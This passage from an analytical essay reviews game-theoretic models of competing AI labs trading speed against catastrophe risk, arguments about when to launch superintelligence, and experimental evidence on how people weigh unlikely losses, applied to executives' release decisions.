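| What influences the labs | Labs delay if a month is worth at least | Computing power in capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prize and hazard externality (racing) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize only | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
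| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the prize from the race lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the prize then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The prize's share averages 65% across the two orders. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates needs three times as much safety in return for any sacrifice, including worse odds of winning.

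With a full-speed risk of 25%, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. The prize then accounts for 69% of the gap if Gan removes it first, 20% if Gan removes it last, and 44% on average, so the hazard externality accounts for slightly more of the gap than the prize does.

These percentages depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. The 50% research share is also an assumption, and Gan sets how strongly the prize rewards speed so that racing labs end up at that share. This requires a one-year head start to multiply a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5 at 75% risk, but only by about 1.1 at 25%. The prize therefore accounts for whatever speed the discount rate and the hazard externality don't explain.

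Labs might also move at the same speed because they think the danger is low. If they believed that the full-speed risk was 10%, a month's delay at racing speed would be worth only 0.63% to them. Without a prize for arriving first, they would delay only if it were worth at least 0.75%, so they would still put more than half of their computing power into capability research. An outsider who believed the risk was 75% might wrongly conclude that they were racing for a prize.

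The prize becomes unnecessary at full-speed risks below about 11.8%. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, although the risk of a takeoff at full speed should be higher than these general estimates. The value of a month at racing speed is proportional to the cumulative hazard, so it falls below 0.25% when the full-speed risk is about 4%. At that point, even the common rule would let the labs go as fast as they do in the race. Coordination between labs would therefore do little by itself about a tail risk this small, because their joint payoff leaves out the harm to everyone else.

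Safety requirements have a limited effect in this model because labs respond by speeding up. If every lab raises its safety share from 5% to 25%, the share of computing power in capability research rises from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. Gan therefore does not expect the race to slow under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

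### What happens when one company slows down

A lab that slows down alone reduces risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three labs in Gan's model slows to the common-rule speed, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction that the rule would achieve.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about restraint. Each company in their model divides limited resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work, they find that if one company can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only if the prize is large compared with the rest of what they own. If the prize is small, a little restraint by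 one lab makes the others speed up.

The two models agree more closely about the effect of the number of competitors. With two labs instead of three, the takeoff in Gan's model lasts 28 months and the risk is 53%. With four, the labs spend as much on capability research as the model allows. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more companies, a larger share goes towards speed. Beyond a critical number of companies, they all keep racing even though achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at a wide range of mental tasks, has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris that a catastrophe would hurt companies whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

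### Whether a worse catastrophe deters anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes this reasoning further and concludes that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on a race. Pre-emption means acting early so that a rival can't get there first. In Tan's model, two risk-neutral players can deploy AGI. The leader pays an investment cost I and wins V if the system is safe, which has probability q. If it is unsafe, both players lose D. When the follower gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

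leader: qV − (1 − q)D − I

follower: −(1 − q)D

A player prefers leading to following when qV is greater than I, because the loss from a catastrophe is the same in both payoffs and cancels out. Suppose that I is 10, q is 99% and D is 10,000. Each player wants to deploy first once the prize is worth slightly more than 10, but leading has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 111. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the top of the range would rise to about 1,020, but the players would still deploy for a prize worth slightly more than 10.

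The catastrophe cancels out because Tan assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys an equally dangerous system. Waiting then can't prevent anything.

Fudenberg and Koh assume instead that restraint can reduce the danger. Two companies choose how fast to develop while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and the danger depends on how far the more advanced company is above the threshold. A leader who pauses therefore protects both companies. Whether pausing pays depends on how the hazard compares with the profit growth that racing brings. If own progress raises a company's profits at rate α, a rival's progress lowers them at rate β, and safety advances at a fraction g of the maximum development speed, there are two cutoffs:

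lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g)α

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that two level companies gain when both race instead of keeping pace with safety. If the hazard is below this cutoff, racing is worthwhile and lasting restraint is impossible. The upper cutoff is the growth a company gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. If the hazard is above this cutoff, a company does better by slowing down at least briefly, even if its rival keeps racing, so permanent racing by both companies is no longer stable.

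Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up earns 0.3396 if the rival then keeps racing, compared with 0.3448 from racing throughout. If the rival also slows down after catching up, slowing down is the better choice for the leader. This restraint is harder to sustain when progress is hidden, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

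In this model, a severe enough hazard deters racing, contrary to Tan's result. But both models predict a race when catastrophe is unlikely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in a racer's own interest, arguing that the benefits may be smaller than supporters of racing think and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

Tan also shows that believing its own system is safer can strengthen a player's motive to deploy first. If a player thinks its own system has a 99% chance of being safe and its rival's only 98%, deploying first seems to prevent an expected loss of 100, ten times the investment cost in the example. That player would deploy first even if the prize were worthless, and the motive grows with the size of the catastrophe. Häggström describes executives who reason this way, convinced that humanity is better off if their own company wins, but two rivals who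 each think their own system is safer cannot both be right.

### Companies that wait too long

Competition can also make companies too cautious. In the main model of Choi and colleagues, each of two companies can release a system now or test it privately and decide later. A company that finds its released system unsafe can withdraw it and stop further harm.

Suppose that two companies' systems are either both safe or, with a 5% chance, both unsafe. A safe system earns 1 in each of two periods, an unsafe one costs 20, and companies that release at the same time split the earnings or the loss equally. Private tests are perfect, and a company that releases first keeps 70% of the market after the other follows. Each company expects 0.475 if both wait for test results and 0.45 if both release now. If only one releases now, it expects 0.615 and the other expects 0.285. Each company therefore does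 better by releasing now, whatever the other does, so both release and expect slightly less than if both had waited.

Now suppose that tests detect only 80% of unsafe systems and that the chance of an unsafe system is 7%. Together, the companies would earn 0.46 by releasing immediately and 0.43 by waiting, because a public release reveals for certain whether the technology is safe. But a company that releases alone expects to earn 0.18, compared with 0.21 if both wait, so neither wants to go first. The first company would pay for all the harm from an unsafe release, while its rival would learn from the result without sharing that liability.

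Choi and colleagues find that competition tends to cause premature release at lower levels of danger and excessive waiting at higher ones. At still higher levels, the companies are right to wait, at least judged by their joint profits. The companies in the model are risk neutral throughout, so neither a hasty release nor a long delay is good evidence of an attitude to risk. But the finding of excessive waiting applies only to harm that a company can stop, because no one could use what they learned from a release that caused an irreversible catastrophe.

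### The benefits of arriving sooner

The race models mostly count what companies gain. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best for the people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, could lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, the launch raises life expectancy when

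(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years, and it drops to 33% if superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives.

Both limits compare launching now with never launching. The case for accepting risk is much weaker when the alternative is to launch a little later. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, so a 90-day delay would mean about 15 million deaths, or 0.19% of humanity, if superintelligence could have prevented them all. By this count, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.2 percentage points. Bostrom's own timing model makes delay look worse because it assumes one person in 40 dies each year, roughly three times the current rate.

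Even so, in many of Bostrom's scenarios the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, because safety researchers would probably progress fastest once they could study the real system.

Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and prefers the example of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. This changes the reference point, and cumulative prospect theory predicts that someone who sees death from ageing as a nearly certain loss will be risk seeking. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on risk seeking, however, because it also holds for a risk-neutral person. Adding mild risk aversion only makes the recommended delays somewhat longer.

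The most important objection is that the calculation leaves out future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction. Bostrom deliberately leaves their interests for later work. But Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, also leaves them out and still finds a strong case for caution. Jones estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk. The two positions are compatible, since a society could spend heavily on safety and still launch early, but Jones's figures suggest that reducing the risk is very valuable even if the risk is worth accepting.

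People alive today also have different interests, and a company that launches decides for all of them. Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the sick gain more from an early launch, while the young can wait longer for a safer one.

Bostrom warns that pauses can backfire, for example by moving the work to less careful developers or by making people less willing to pause later. A rival's progress also weakens a single company's argument for haste, because if the rival would deliver the same medical benefits a few months later, the company's delay does patients little harm. Bostrom's argument about deaths from delay is also a poor guide to releasing an ordinary new model, which may not bring the end of ageing any closer.

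### Telling the explanations apart

An executive who accepts Bostrom's argument takes a risk because of a belief about the benefits, one who wants the prize responds to an incentive, and a third may like the gamble itself. All three might release the same model on the same day. Their reactions to a change in circumstances are better evidence of their motives than a single release, provided that the three explanations predict different reactions.

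A higher cost of delay is a poor test by itself because it makes release more attractive under every explanation. Raising the possible harm in the same proportion makes the test more informative, because a company with a cap on its losses then has more reason to release, while the formulas of cumulative prospect theory predict no change. A rival's slowdown is a useful test of whether the prize drives release, because in Gan's model the prize is the only reason for a lab to respond to another lab's speed.

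In the table's attitude column, the executive is assumed to follow cumulative prospect theory. In the belief column, the executive thinks the danger is much smaller than stated. In the incentive column, the executive is risk-neutral, and the company bears only part of the loss or hopes to win a prize.

| Change | Attitude | Belief | Incentive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay cost rises | Release more likely | Release more likely | Release more likely |
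| Delay cost and possible harm rise in proportion | No change | No change | Release more likely if the company's loss has a cap |
| A rival slows down | No change, unless the executive measures success against the rival | No change, unless the executive expected the rival to cause the catastrophe anyway | Delay usually more likely if there is a large prize; otherwise little change |
| Liability grows | Little change, because the executive already counts the whole loss | Little change if the executive thinks a catastrophe is almost impossible | Delay more likely, until the company can pay no more |
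| Stated probability rises from 0.1% to 1% | Delay more likely, but the decision weight rises less than fivefold | No change unless the executive believes the new figure | Delay more likely, but the company's expected loss may still be below the cost of delay |

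## Laboratory tests with stated probabilities

In most laboratory tests of the fourfold pattern, experimenters tell participants the exact odds, and participants alone bear any loss. Beliefs and incentives are then much the same for everyone, so differences in what people choose must come from their attitudes to risk or from mistakes. AI executives never decide under these conditions, but other kinds of evidence rarely separate beliefs, incentives and risk attitudes as cleanly. The results on unlikely losses matter most for a release decision, but the experiments disagree most about them.

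### The 1992 study and later replications

Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford. Each student attended three one-hour sessions and received $25 whatever they chose, so the gains and losses were hypothetical. On each trial, a computer showed a gamble, such as a 5% chance of losing $100, together with its expected value and seven sure amounts. The student said whether they preferred each sure amount to the gamble. A second list with more closely spaced amounts then narrowed down the point at which the student switched. Tversky and Kahneman used this point as the gamble's cash value. Each student valued 56 gambles, half of them involving losses.

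The participants' choices fitted the pattern in 78% of cases for unlikely gains, 88% for likely gains, 80% for unlikely losses and 87% for likely losses. "Unlikely" means a probability of 10% or less, and "likely" means 50% or more.

Individual answers were much less regular. When students valued the same gamble in two different sessions, the correlation between their answers averaged only 0.55. Tversky and Kahneman also found no general taste for risk. Students who were unusually cautious about unlikely losses were hardly more cautious than others about likely losses. Those who put the highest values on unlikely gains tended, if anything, to be more cautious about unlikely losses. On this evidence, we can infer little about whether technology founders would accept a small chance of catastrophe from the fact that many of them have bet years of work on a long shot.

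Tversky and Kahneman defended the use of hypothetical money by citing an experiment by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata in Beijing, where students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. The students valued a 5% chance of a prize at about three times its expected value. People apparently still overvalue small chances when large sums of real money are at stake, at least for gains.

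The older results have also held up across countries. In 2020, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put questions from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper to about 4,000 people in 19 countries and reproduced roughly 94% of the results, although the effects were often weaker. The replication is good evidence that people in many places answer these questions similarly, but because the questions were also hypothetical, it doesn't show what people would do with their own money.

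### Prices and choices

With real money, the pattern seems to depend on how the experimenter asks about the gambles. Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund, in *The Fourfold Pattern of Risk Attitudes in Choice and Pricing Tasks*, gave university students $22 and showed them six gambles. Three offered a chance of winning $20 and three a chance of losing $20, at probabilities of 10%, 40% and 80%. One decision, picked at random, counted for real.

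In the pricing task, students stated the maximum they would pay to play a gamble on a gain, or to avoid a gamble on a loss. The experimenter then drew a random price, and students paid that price only if it was no higher than their stated maximum. Because the stated maximum affected whether students paid but not how much, they did best by stating their true maximum. In the choice task, students chose between a gamble and its expected value, for example between a 10% chance of losing $20 and losing $2 for certain.

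| | The pattern predicts | Share who fitted it when pricing | Share who fitted it when choosing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlikely gain (10%) | Risk seeking | 47% | 50% |
| Likely gain (80%) | Risk averse | 88% | 44% |
| Unlikely loss (10%) | Risk averse | 69% | 31% |
| Likely loss (80%) | Risk seeking | 81% | 41% |

The table gives the first answers of 32 students who began with pricing and 64 who began with choosing. In the last column, random choices would fit the prediction half the time. The pattern did no better than that overall, and it did clearly worse for unlikely losses. Students who named a price offered an average of $5.70 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $20, nearly three times the expected loss. Yet when other students could pay $2 to avoid the same gamble, 69% took the gamble. Cumulative prospect theory predicts that people will avoid a gamble with these odds if the possible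 loss is more than 7.5 times the sure loss, and here it was ten times.

The difference remained when students later saw all their prices and choices side by side and could change them. As a further check, Harbaugh and colleagues recruited 32 new participants and added a "don't care" option to the choice task. None of the 32 showed the full fourfold pattern when choosing, and five showed its exact opposite.

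One possible reason is that people find it hard to price a gamble and use a rule of thumb instead. They might start halfway between the best and worst outcomes, then move towards the more likely one. They could then price a 10% chance of $20 at $5, whether the $20 is a gain or a loss. That looks like risk seeking for the gain and risk aversion for the loss, even if the person has no particular attitude to risk in either case.

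A release decision is usually closer to the choice task. Executives choose between keeping a launch date and accepting a proposal for more safety work. Nobody normally asks them to name the longest delay they would accept to remove a given risk. If executives respond as the students did, they may show less caution about unlikely disasters than the 1992 results suggest.

Harbaugh and colleagues give the example of a car buyer who may choose a cheaper model without a certain safety feature over one that has it, but who pays for the feature when the salesperson offers it as an extra. Before anyone mentions the launch date, a safety team could similarly ask how many weeks of delay a risk would justify.

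But people also show the pattern when they choose directly between options instead of naming prices. Most of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents preferred a small sure loss to a 0.1% chance of a loss 1,000 times as large. In *Anomalies to Markowitz's Hypothesis and a Prospect-Theoretical Interpretation*, Scholten and Read had participants choose between gambles on $100 and the gambles' expected values. With probabilities of 5% and 95%, the participants as a group clearly showed the fourfold pattern. All four parts of it appeared in the choices of 28% of the 255 people in one experiment and 26% of the 569 in another, compared with about 6% if everyone had chosen at random. At least 44% and 40% showed both of the parts that concern losses, compared with 25% by chance.

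These choices were hypothetical. The students in the pricing experiment could lose real money, though only money they had just received. Either difference could matter. Harbaugh and colleagues cite an experiment by Susan Laury and Charles Holt in which people were risk seeking about hypothetical losses but risk neutral about real ones.

### Insurance against unlikely losses

Delaying a release resembles buying insurance, but early laboratory work on insurance contradicted the fourfold pattern. In 1977, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues reported that people bought insurance more readily against likely small losses than against unlikely large ones, even when the expected loss was the same. They suggested that people ignore a hazard until its probability passes some threshold.

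Such a threshold would be worse for AI safety than ordinary risk seeking. A risk-seeking executive may still delay a release if the possible catastrophe is large enough, but one who treats a one-in-a-thousand chance as zero will release the model however large the catastrophe could be.

In a 1993 study by Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey, participants bid for insurance against losing real money. When the chance of a loss was low, some bid nothing, while others bid far more than the expected loss.

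An average hides this kind of split. Suppose the expected loss is 40 cents, half the participants bid nothing and the other half bid $2. The average bid is $1, two and a half times the expected loss, which looks like the mild caution of the fourfold pattern even though nobody behaved that way. If two executives make the final decision and each is equally likely to belong to either group, they will both neglect the risk a quarter of the time, both worry about it a quarter of the time, and disagree the other half of the time, when the release will depend on who prevails.

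In 2009, Susan Laury, Melayne McInnes and Todd Swarthout reported the opposite of Slovic's result, using an experiment designed to avoid possible flaws in the earlier ones. Participants first earned the money they could lose. When the expected loss and the insurer's mark-up stayed constant, they bought more insurance against rarer, larger losses, as the fourfold pattern predicts. Low probability alone therefore can't explain why people outside the laboratory often fail to insure against disasters.

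Real money was at stake both here and in the choice task where most students took the gamble, so payment alone doesn't explain the different results. People may see an insurance premium as an ordinary price for protection but a sure loss in a game as just a loss. If executives think the same way, they may accept several weeks of safety testing more easily as a routine item in the launch budget than as a proposed delay.

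### How the size of the loss matters

In 1952, the economist Harry Markowitz suggested that attitudes to risk reverse as the stakes grow. In an informal survey, people preferred losing 10 cents for certain to a one-in-ten chance of losing $1, but preferred a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million to losing $1 million for certain. If Markowitz was right, experiments with small losses would greatly overstate how careful people are about large ones.

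Scholten and Read tested this with 189 people who chose between a sure loss and a 10% chance of losing ten times as much. The losses were hypothetical, and the sure loss ranged from 25 cents to $25,000. As a group, participants were risk averse at every size of loss. The results fit Markowitz's prediction for gains better, with about three quarters of participants switching from risk seeking to risk aversion as the prizes grew.

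The same participants reacted to growing losses in very different ways. Many answered inconsistently, so the experimenters assigned them to the pattern their answers most resembled. By this classification, the largest group, 28% of all participants, was cautious at every size of loss. Another 20% changed from caution to gambling as the losses grew, as Markowitz expected. In a separate experiment with even odds, the largest group (31%) did the reverse and became more cautious as the losses grew.

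Earlier experiments also had mixed results. According to Scholten and Read, John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker found in 1980 that people facing a 1% chance of a loss moved from risk aversion to risk seeking as the sure loss rose from $1 to $10,000. This is the most worrying result for a developer facing a small chance of catastrophe, although the participants were fairly evenly divided. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn found that people became less cautious about a 10% chance of a loss as the amounts grew in one study with hypothetical payments, but more cautious in a study with real payments as the sure loss rose from 10 cents to $10.

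The usual formulas of cumulative prospect theory do not allow for such changes. At a 1% chance of disaster, the break-even factor is 39 whether delay costs $1 or $1 billion. Scholten and Read instead let people's sensitivity to losses vary with the size of the loss, and from one person to another. The factor then rises for someone whose sensitivity falls off faster at high stakes and drops below 39 for someone whose sensitivity grows with the size of the loss. If the exponent in the value function averaged 0.70 instead of 0.88 over the range from the cost of delay to the catastrophe, the factor would be 100 and the person would be no more cautious than a risk-neutral one. Nobody has measured the exponent for catastrophic losses, so the theory can't reliably predict whether the factor would rise or fall for a typical person.

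The differences between people could be very large. Scholten and Read used illustrative formulas for four types of people to calculate what each would pay to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1,000, an expected loss of $10. The results were $11, $16, $193 and $255. These prices are simulated, not observed, but they suggest that who runs a company matters more than what the average person would do.

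### Whether people treat losses as losses

The predictions so far rest on the assumption that people judge a loss separately from the money they already have. Harrison and Swarthout (2016) tested this assumption in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* with 177 undergraduates and 94 MBA students. Each student made 100 choices between two gambles, and one of those choices was played for real money. For gambles with losses, the experimenters first gave the students enough money to cover any loss. The MBA students could lose up to $500.

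Someone who receives $70 and then loses $35 has lost half of the $70 but is still $35 better off overall. Most students behaved as if they considered only the final amount. Harrison and Swarthout call this finding "devastating" for cumulative prospect theory in these data, because the theory assumes that people react to the loss itself.

They also asked which of several theories best described each student. Expected utility theory, in which people use the true probabilities, best described just over a quarter of the undergraduates. Most of the others fitted rank-dependent utility, which allows distorted probabilities but treats gains and losses the same way. Cumulative prospect theory was the best fit for almost none of the students, yet direct statistical comparisons favoured it over each of its rivals when the experimenters pooled everyone's choices.

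If executives are like these students, it may matter little whether a board describes delay as a loss or compares the company's total value under each option, because the executives will work out the totals anyway. But people may treat money given to them by an experimenter differently from their own property. Support for cumulative prospect theory was stronger when students first earned their money in a quiz, and founders presumably feel they have earned their companies.

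Harrison and Swarthout also criticise how researchers use the median estimates from 1992. The student with the median exponent need not have had the median weighting parameter, so the two medians together may describe no actual student. The 1992 paper also gives no margins of error. The break-even factor of 39 comes from combining these medians, so it is only a rough indication of where a composite person would switch.

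### Risk or complexity

*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) challenged the idea that the fourfold pattern has much to do with risk. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes containing gains, losses or nothing. Suppose that ten boxes each contain a loss of $25 and the other 90 are empty. In the ordinary version, the computer opens one box at random, so the participant has a 10% chance of losing $25. In the "mirror" version, the participant receives the average of all 100 boxes, which is a certain loss of $2.50. Because the mirror version involves no risk, valuing it at anything other than a $2.50 loss is a mistake.

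Participants made the same mistakes with mirrors as with lotteries. They treated the mirror of an unlikely loss as worse than it was and the mirror of a likely loss as better. On average, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and people who showed it strongly in one tended to show it strongly in the other. Standard theories of risk predict the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14% of participants behaved that way. Changing how participants were asked for their values had about four times as much effect as removing the risk.

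Oprea concludes that the pattern mostly reflects the difficulty of valuing something with many parts. If so, an executive who gives too much weight to an unlikely catastrophe is making an error, and may want to correct it once somebody points it out. This difficulty would be a fourth explanation, alongside attitudes, beliefs and incentives. But better arithmetic might not remove the error. Oprea found similar results with only four boxes, where the sums are easy, and the students in the 1992 study had the expected value on their screens.

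The most serious objection is that many participants may not have understood the task. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, reanalysed the data and found that 75% of participants made errors on the comprehension questions. These participants also chose plainly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies.

Confusion can produce answers that resemble the fourfold pattern. If the correct value of a loss is $2.50 on a scale from $0 to $25, a careless answer can be too low by at most $2.50 but too high by up to $22.50. Careless answers will therefore overstate unlikely losses on average and, by the same logic, understate likely ones. The same problem can arise when an executive has to name an acceptable delay for a tiny risk. The answer can't go below zero days but can go far above, so some of the apparent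 caution in such answers may be noise.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) accepts that the median pattern in mirrors seems to disappear among the participants who made no errors, but the pattern remains in the mean. For example, if six people value a $2.50 loss correctly and four put it at $7.50, the median is $2.50 and the mean is $4.50. Most have understood the task, but a sizeable minority still errs in the direction of the fourfold pattern.

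In a post about the dispute on the blog Data Colada, one of the critics adds that the 2024 paper does not explain how complexity would lead to the same predictions as prospect theory. The halfway rule from the pricing experiment is one possible explanation, because someone who uses it would make the same mistakes with or without risk.

Whether caution about unlikely losses is a preference or a mistake may not matter for predicting a single decision, but it matters more when applying laboratory results to a company. Online participants spend a minute or two on each question, while executives at an AI developer can spend weeks on a release and have experts check their reasoning. If the pattern is mainly a mistake, the participants who understood the task are the better guide to how executives behave, and the evidence for Oprea's conclusion is weakest among those participants.

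### From small stakes to catastrophe

A catastrophe that costs $1 trillion is 2.5 billion times as large as the biggest loss in the 1992 study, a hypothetical $400. Choices about small bets are a poor guide to choices about such large losses. In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin considered someone who would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich or poor they were. This preference seems ordinary, but under expected utility theory it implies that the same person would turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all. Prospect theory avoids this absurd result by measuring outcomes from a reference point, but its predictions for very large losses still extrapolate far beyond the data.

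Better funding would only partly solve the problem. Experimenters can offer students three months' income as a prize, as they did in Beijing, but they can't ethically take that much away. Participants in experiments on real losses can therefore usually lose only a small sum or money that the experimenter has provided, and they carry on with their lives as before. We can learn almost nothing from cash experiments about losses that end a company or kill the people who made the decision.

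These experiments also differ from a release in who bears the loss. A participant who gambles and loses $20 harms nobody else, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would have had no part in the decision. Some executives may be more careful with other people's lives than with their own money, and others may be less careful. An experiment in which all losses fall on the participant can't measure this difference.

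Small stakes are more informative about which features of a decision can change people's minds. If the same 10% chance of losing $20 leads most people to overpay for safety in one task and to gamble in another, it would be rash to assume that a company's executives bring the same attitude to risk to every release. Larger stakes might make executives think harder and depend less on the wording, though the Beijing students still gave far too much weight to a 5% chance when several months' income was at stake.

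Experimenters also tell participants the odds and give them little other information. Executives who read that a release has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe may have already released a dozen models without a catastrophe, and they may trust that experience more than the reported probability.

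## Experiments in which rare losses are learned from experience

People who learn about a rare loss from their own past outcomes often take it less seriously than people who read its exact probability. Psychologists call this the description-experience gap. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) illustrates it with a childhood vaccine. Parents who look up the side effects read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure. Doctors know the same figure, but they have also vaccinated many children, usually without seeing a seizure. Similarly, an executive who has overseen a dozen uneventful launches may take a rare failure less seriously than a new board member who has only read the safety report.

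### Learning the odds by sampling

Hertwig and colleagues asked 100 students at the Technion in Israel to choose between pairs of options. Half of the students read the odds on a screen. The others saw two unmarked buttons, one for each option. Each press showed one outcome, drawn at random according to that option's odds, and students could press the buttons as often as they liked. When they felt confident, they chose one button for a final draw that counted for real money, at two cents a point.

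Four of the six problems offered a choice between a sure amount and a gamble. The table shows the percentages of students who took the gamble, each based on 25 students.

| Choice | The fourfold pattern predicts | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win 3 for certain, or a 10% chance of winning 32 | Risk seeking | 48% | 20% |
| Win 3 for certain, or an 80% chance of winning 4 | Risk averse | 36% | 88% |
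| Lose 3 for certain, or a 10% chance of losing 32 | Risk averse | 36% | 72% |
| Lose 3 for certain, or an 80% chance of losing 4 | Risk seeking | 72% | 44% |

The choices of students who read the odds fitted the fourfold pattern in three of the four problems and split almost evenly in the fourth, which involved an unlikely gain. In each of the four problems, most students who sampled outcomes instead chose against the pattern.

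The choice involving an unlikely loss is the closest to a release decision, with delay as the sure loss of 3 and release as the 10% chance of losing 32. The possible loss is almost 11 times the sure one, well above the break-even factor of 7.5. Of the participants who were told the odds, 64% took the sure loss, compared with only 28% of those who learned the odds by sampling.

In the other two problems, both options were gambles. In one, 64% preferred a 2.5% chance of winning 32 to a 25% chance of winning 3 after reading the odds, compared with 12% after sampling. In the other, which offered a 20% chance of 4 or a 25% chance of 3, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

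### The size of the gap

Across all six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Later experiments mostly found smaller differences. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and put the average gap at 9.7 or 13.4 points, depending on the measure.

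The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a sure outcome and a gamble, but about 7.5 when both options were gambles. When one option was a sure outcome, the gap also grew as the rare event became rarer. The gap shrank as people worked through more problems. Paying people according to their choices made no detectable difference to it.

A developer that sees delay as a sure loss faces the kind of choice in which the gap is larger. If a rival might release something equally dangerous in the meantime, delay is also a gamble, and these results suggest that past experience would affect the decision less.

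### Samples that miss the rare event

Small samples explain much of the gap. The students in the 2004 experiment typically drew only 15 times, or about seven times from each button. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. In the problem that resembles a release decision, 12 students saw the large loss less often than expected from its probability, and all 12 took the gamble. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected, only six took the gamble.

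Wulff and colleagues found that in 36% of all trials, people had not seen every possible outcome when they chose. They also cite an experiment in which people typically drew 18 samples when alone but only one when competing with others. If competition has a similar effect on AI developers, they will test less before release and find fewer of the rare failures.

A student who has never seen the large loss is mistaken about what the button can do, so their choice reveals little about their attitude to risk. AI executives, by contrast, know that a catastrophe is possible even though none of their releases has caused one. In *Sample decisions with description and experience*, Klingebiel and Zhu (2022) point out that experimenters who told participants every possible outcome found little underweighting of rare events, and sometimes found overweighting. The 72% who gambled after sampling are therefore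 probably a poor guide to what executives would do.

Erev's *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* describes an experiment that comes closer to the position of AI developers. Participants read the exact odds of a choice between losing 1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. The two options have equal expected value, but the formulas of cumulative prospect theory predict that the typical person will take the sure loss. At a 5% chance, they predict indifference when the possible loss is about 12 times the sure loss, and here it is 20 times. Before any feedback, 51% of participants took the sure loss. They then made the same choice repeatedly, seeing the result each time, and after five rounds with feedback they took the gamble 65% of the time.

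Knowing the odds therefore didn't stop participants from becoming less cautious. But the stakes were small, and a 1-in-20 loss is common enough for many participants to have seen it within the 25 rounds. We can't tell from this how executives would respond to a far rarer loss that none of them has seen.

### Recent outcomes

People who rely on recent outcomes will tend to neglect a rare loss, because it is unlikely to be among the last few outcomes. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into an earlier and a later half. The average payoffs in the later half predicted 75% of the final choices, while those in the earlier half predicted 59%.

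Wulff and colleagues found that later draws predicted choices better than earlier ones when people decided for themselves when to stop, but not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. One possible explanation is that people stop as soon as a few good or bad results are enough for them to choose. The last draws would then match the final choice even if people remembered all the draws equally well.

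Erev reports that in experiments with repeated choices, people responded least to a rare, extreme outcome three rounds after it occurred and most strongly 11 to 16 rounds after it. Erev's explanation is that people look for past situations that resemble the present one. Just after a rare loss they find few, so they rely on a very small sample. If executives reason the same way, they may not be most cautious right after an accident.

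### Whether experience changes decision weights

Suppose one executive reads that a loss has a 10% probability, while another has seen it happen in exactly 10 of 100 cases. If the second executive still gives the loss less weight, small samples can't be the reason. Wulff and colleagues tested for this by selecting trials in which the frequency people saw was within a tenth of the true probability, and the gap between choices based on description and choices based on experience persisted. Experiments designed to reduce or remove sampling error also left an average gap of 14.8 points, with individual results ranging from 3.5 to 26.1.

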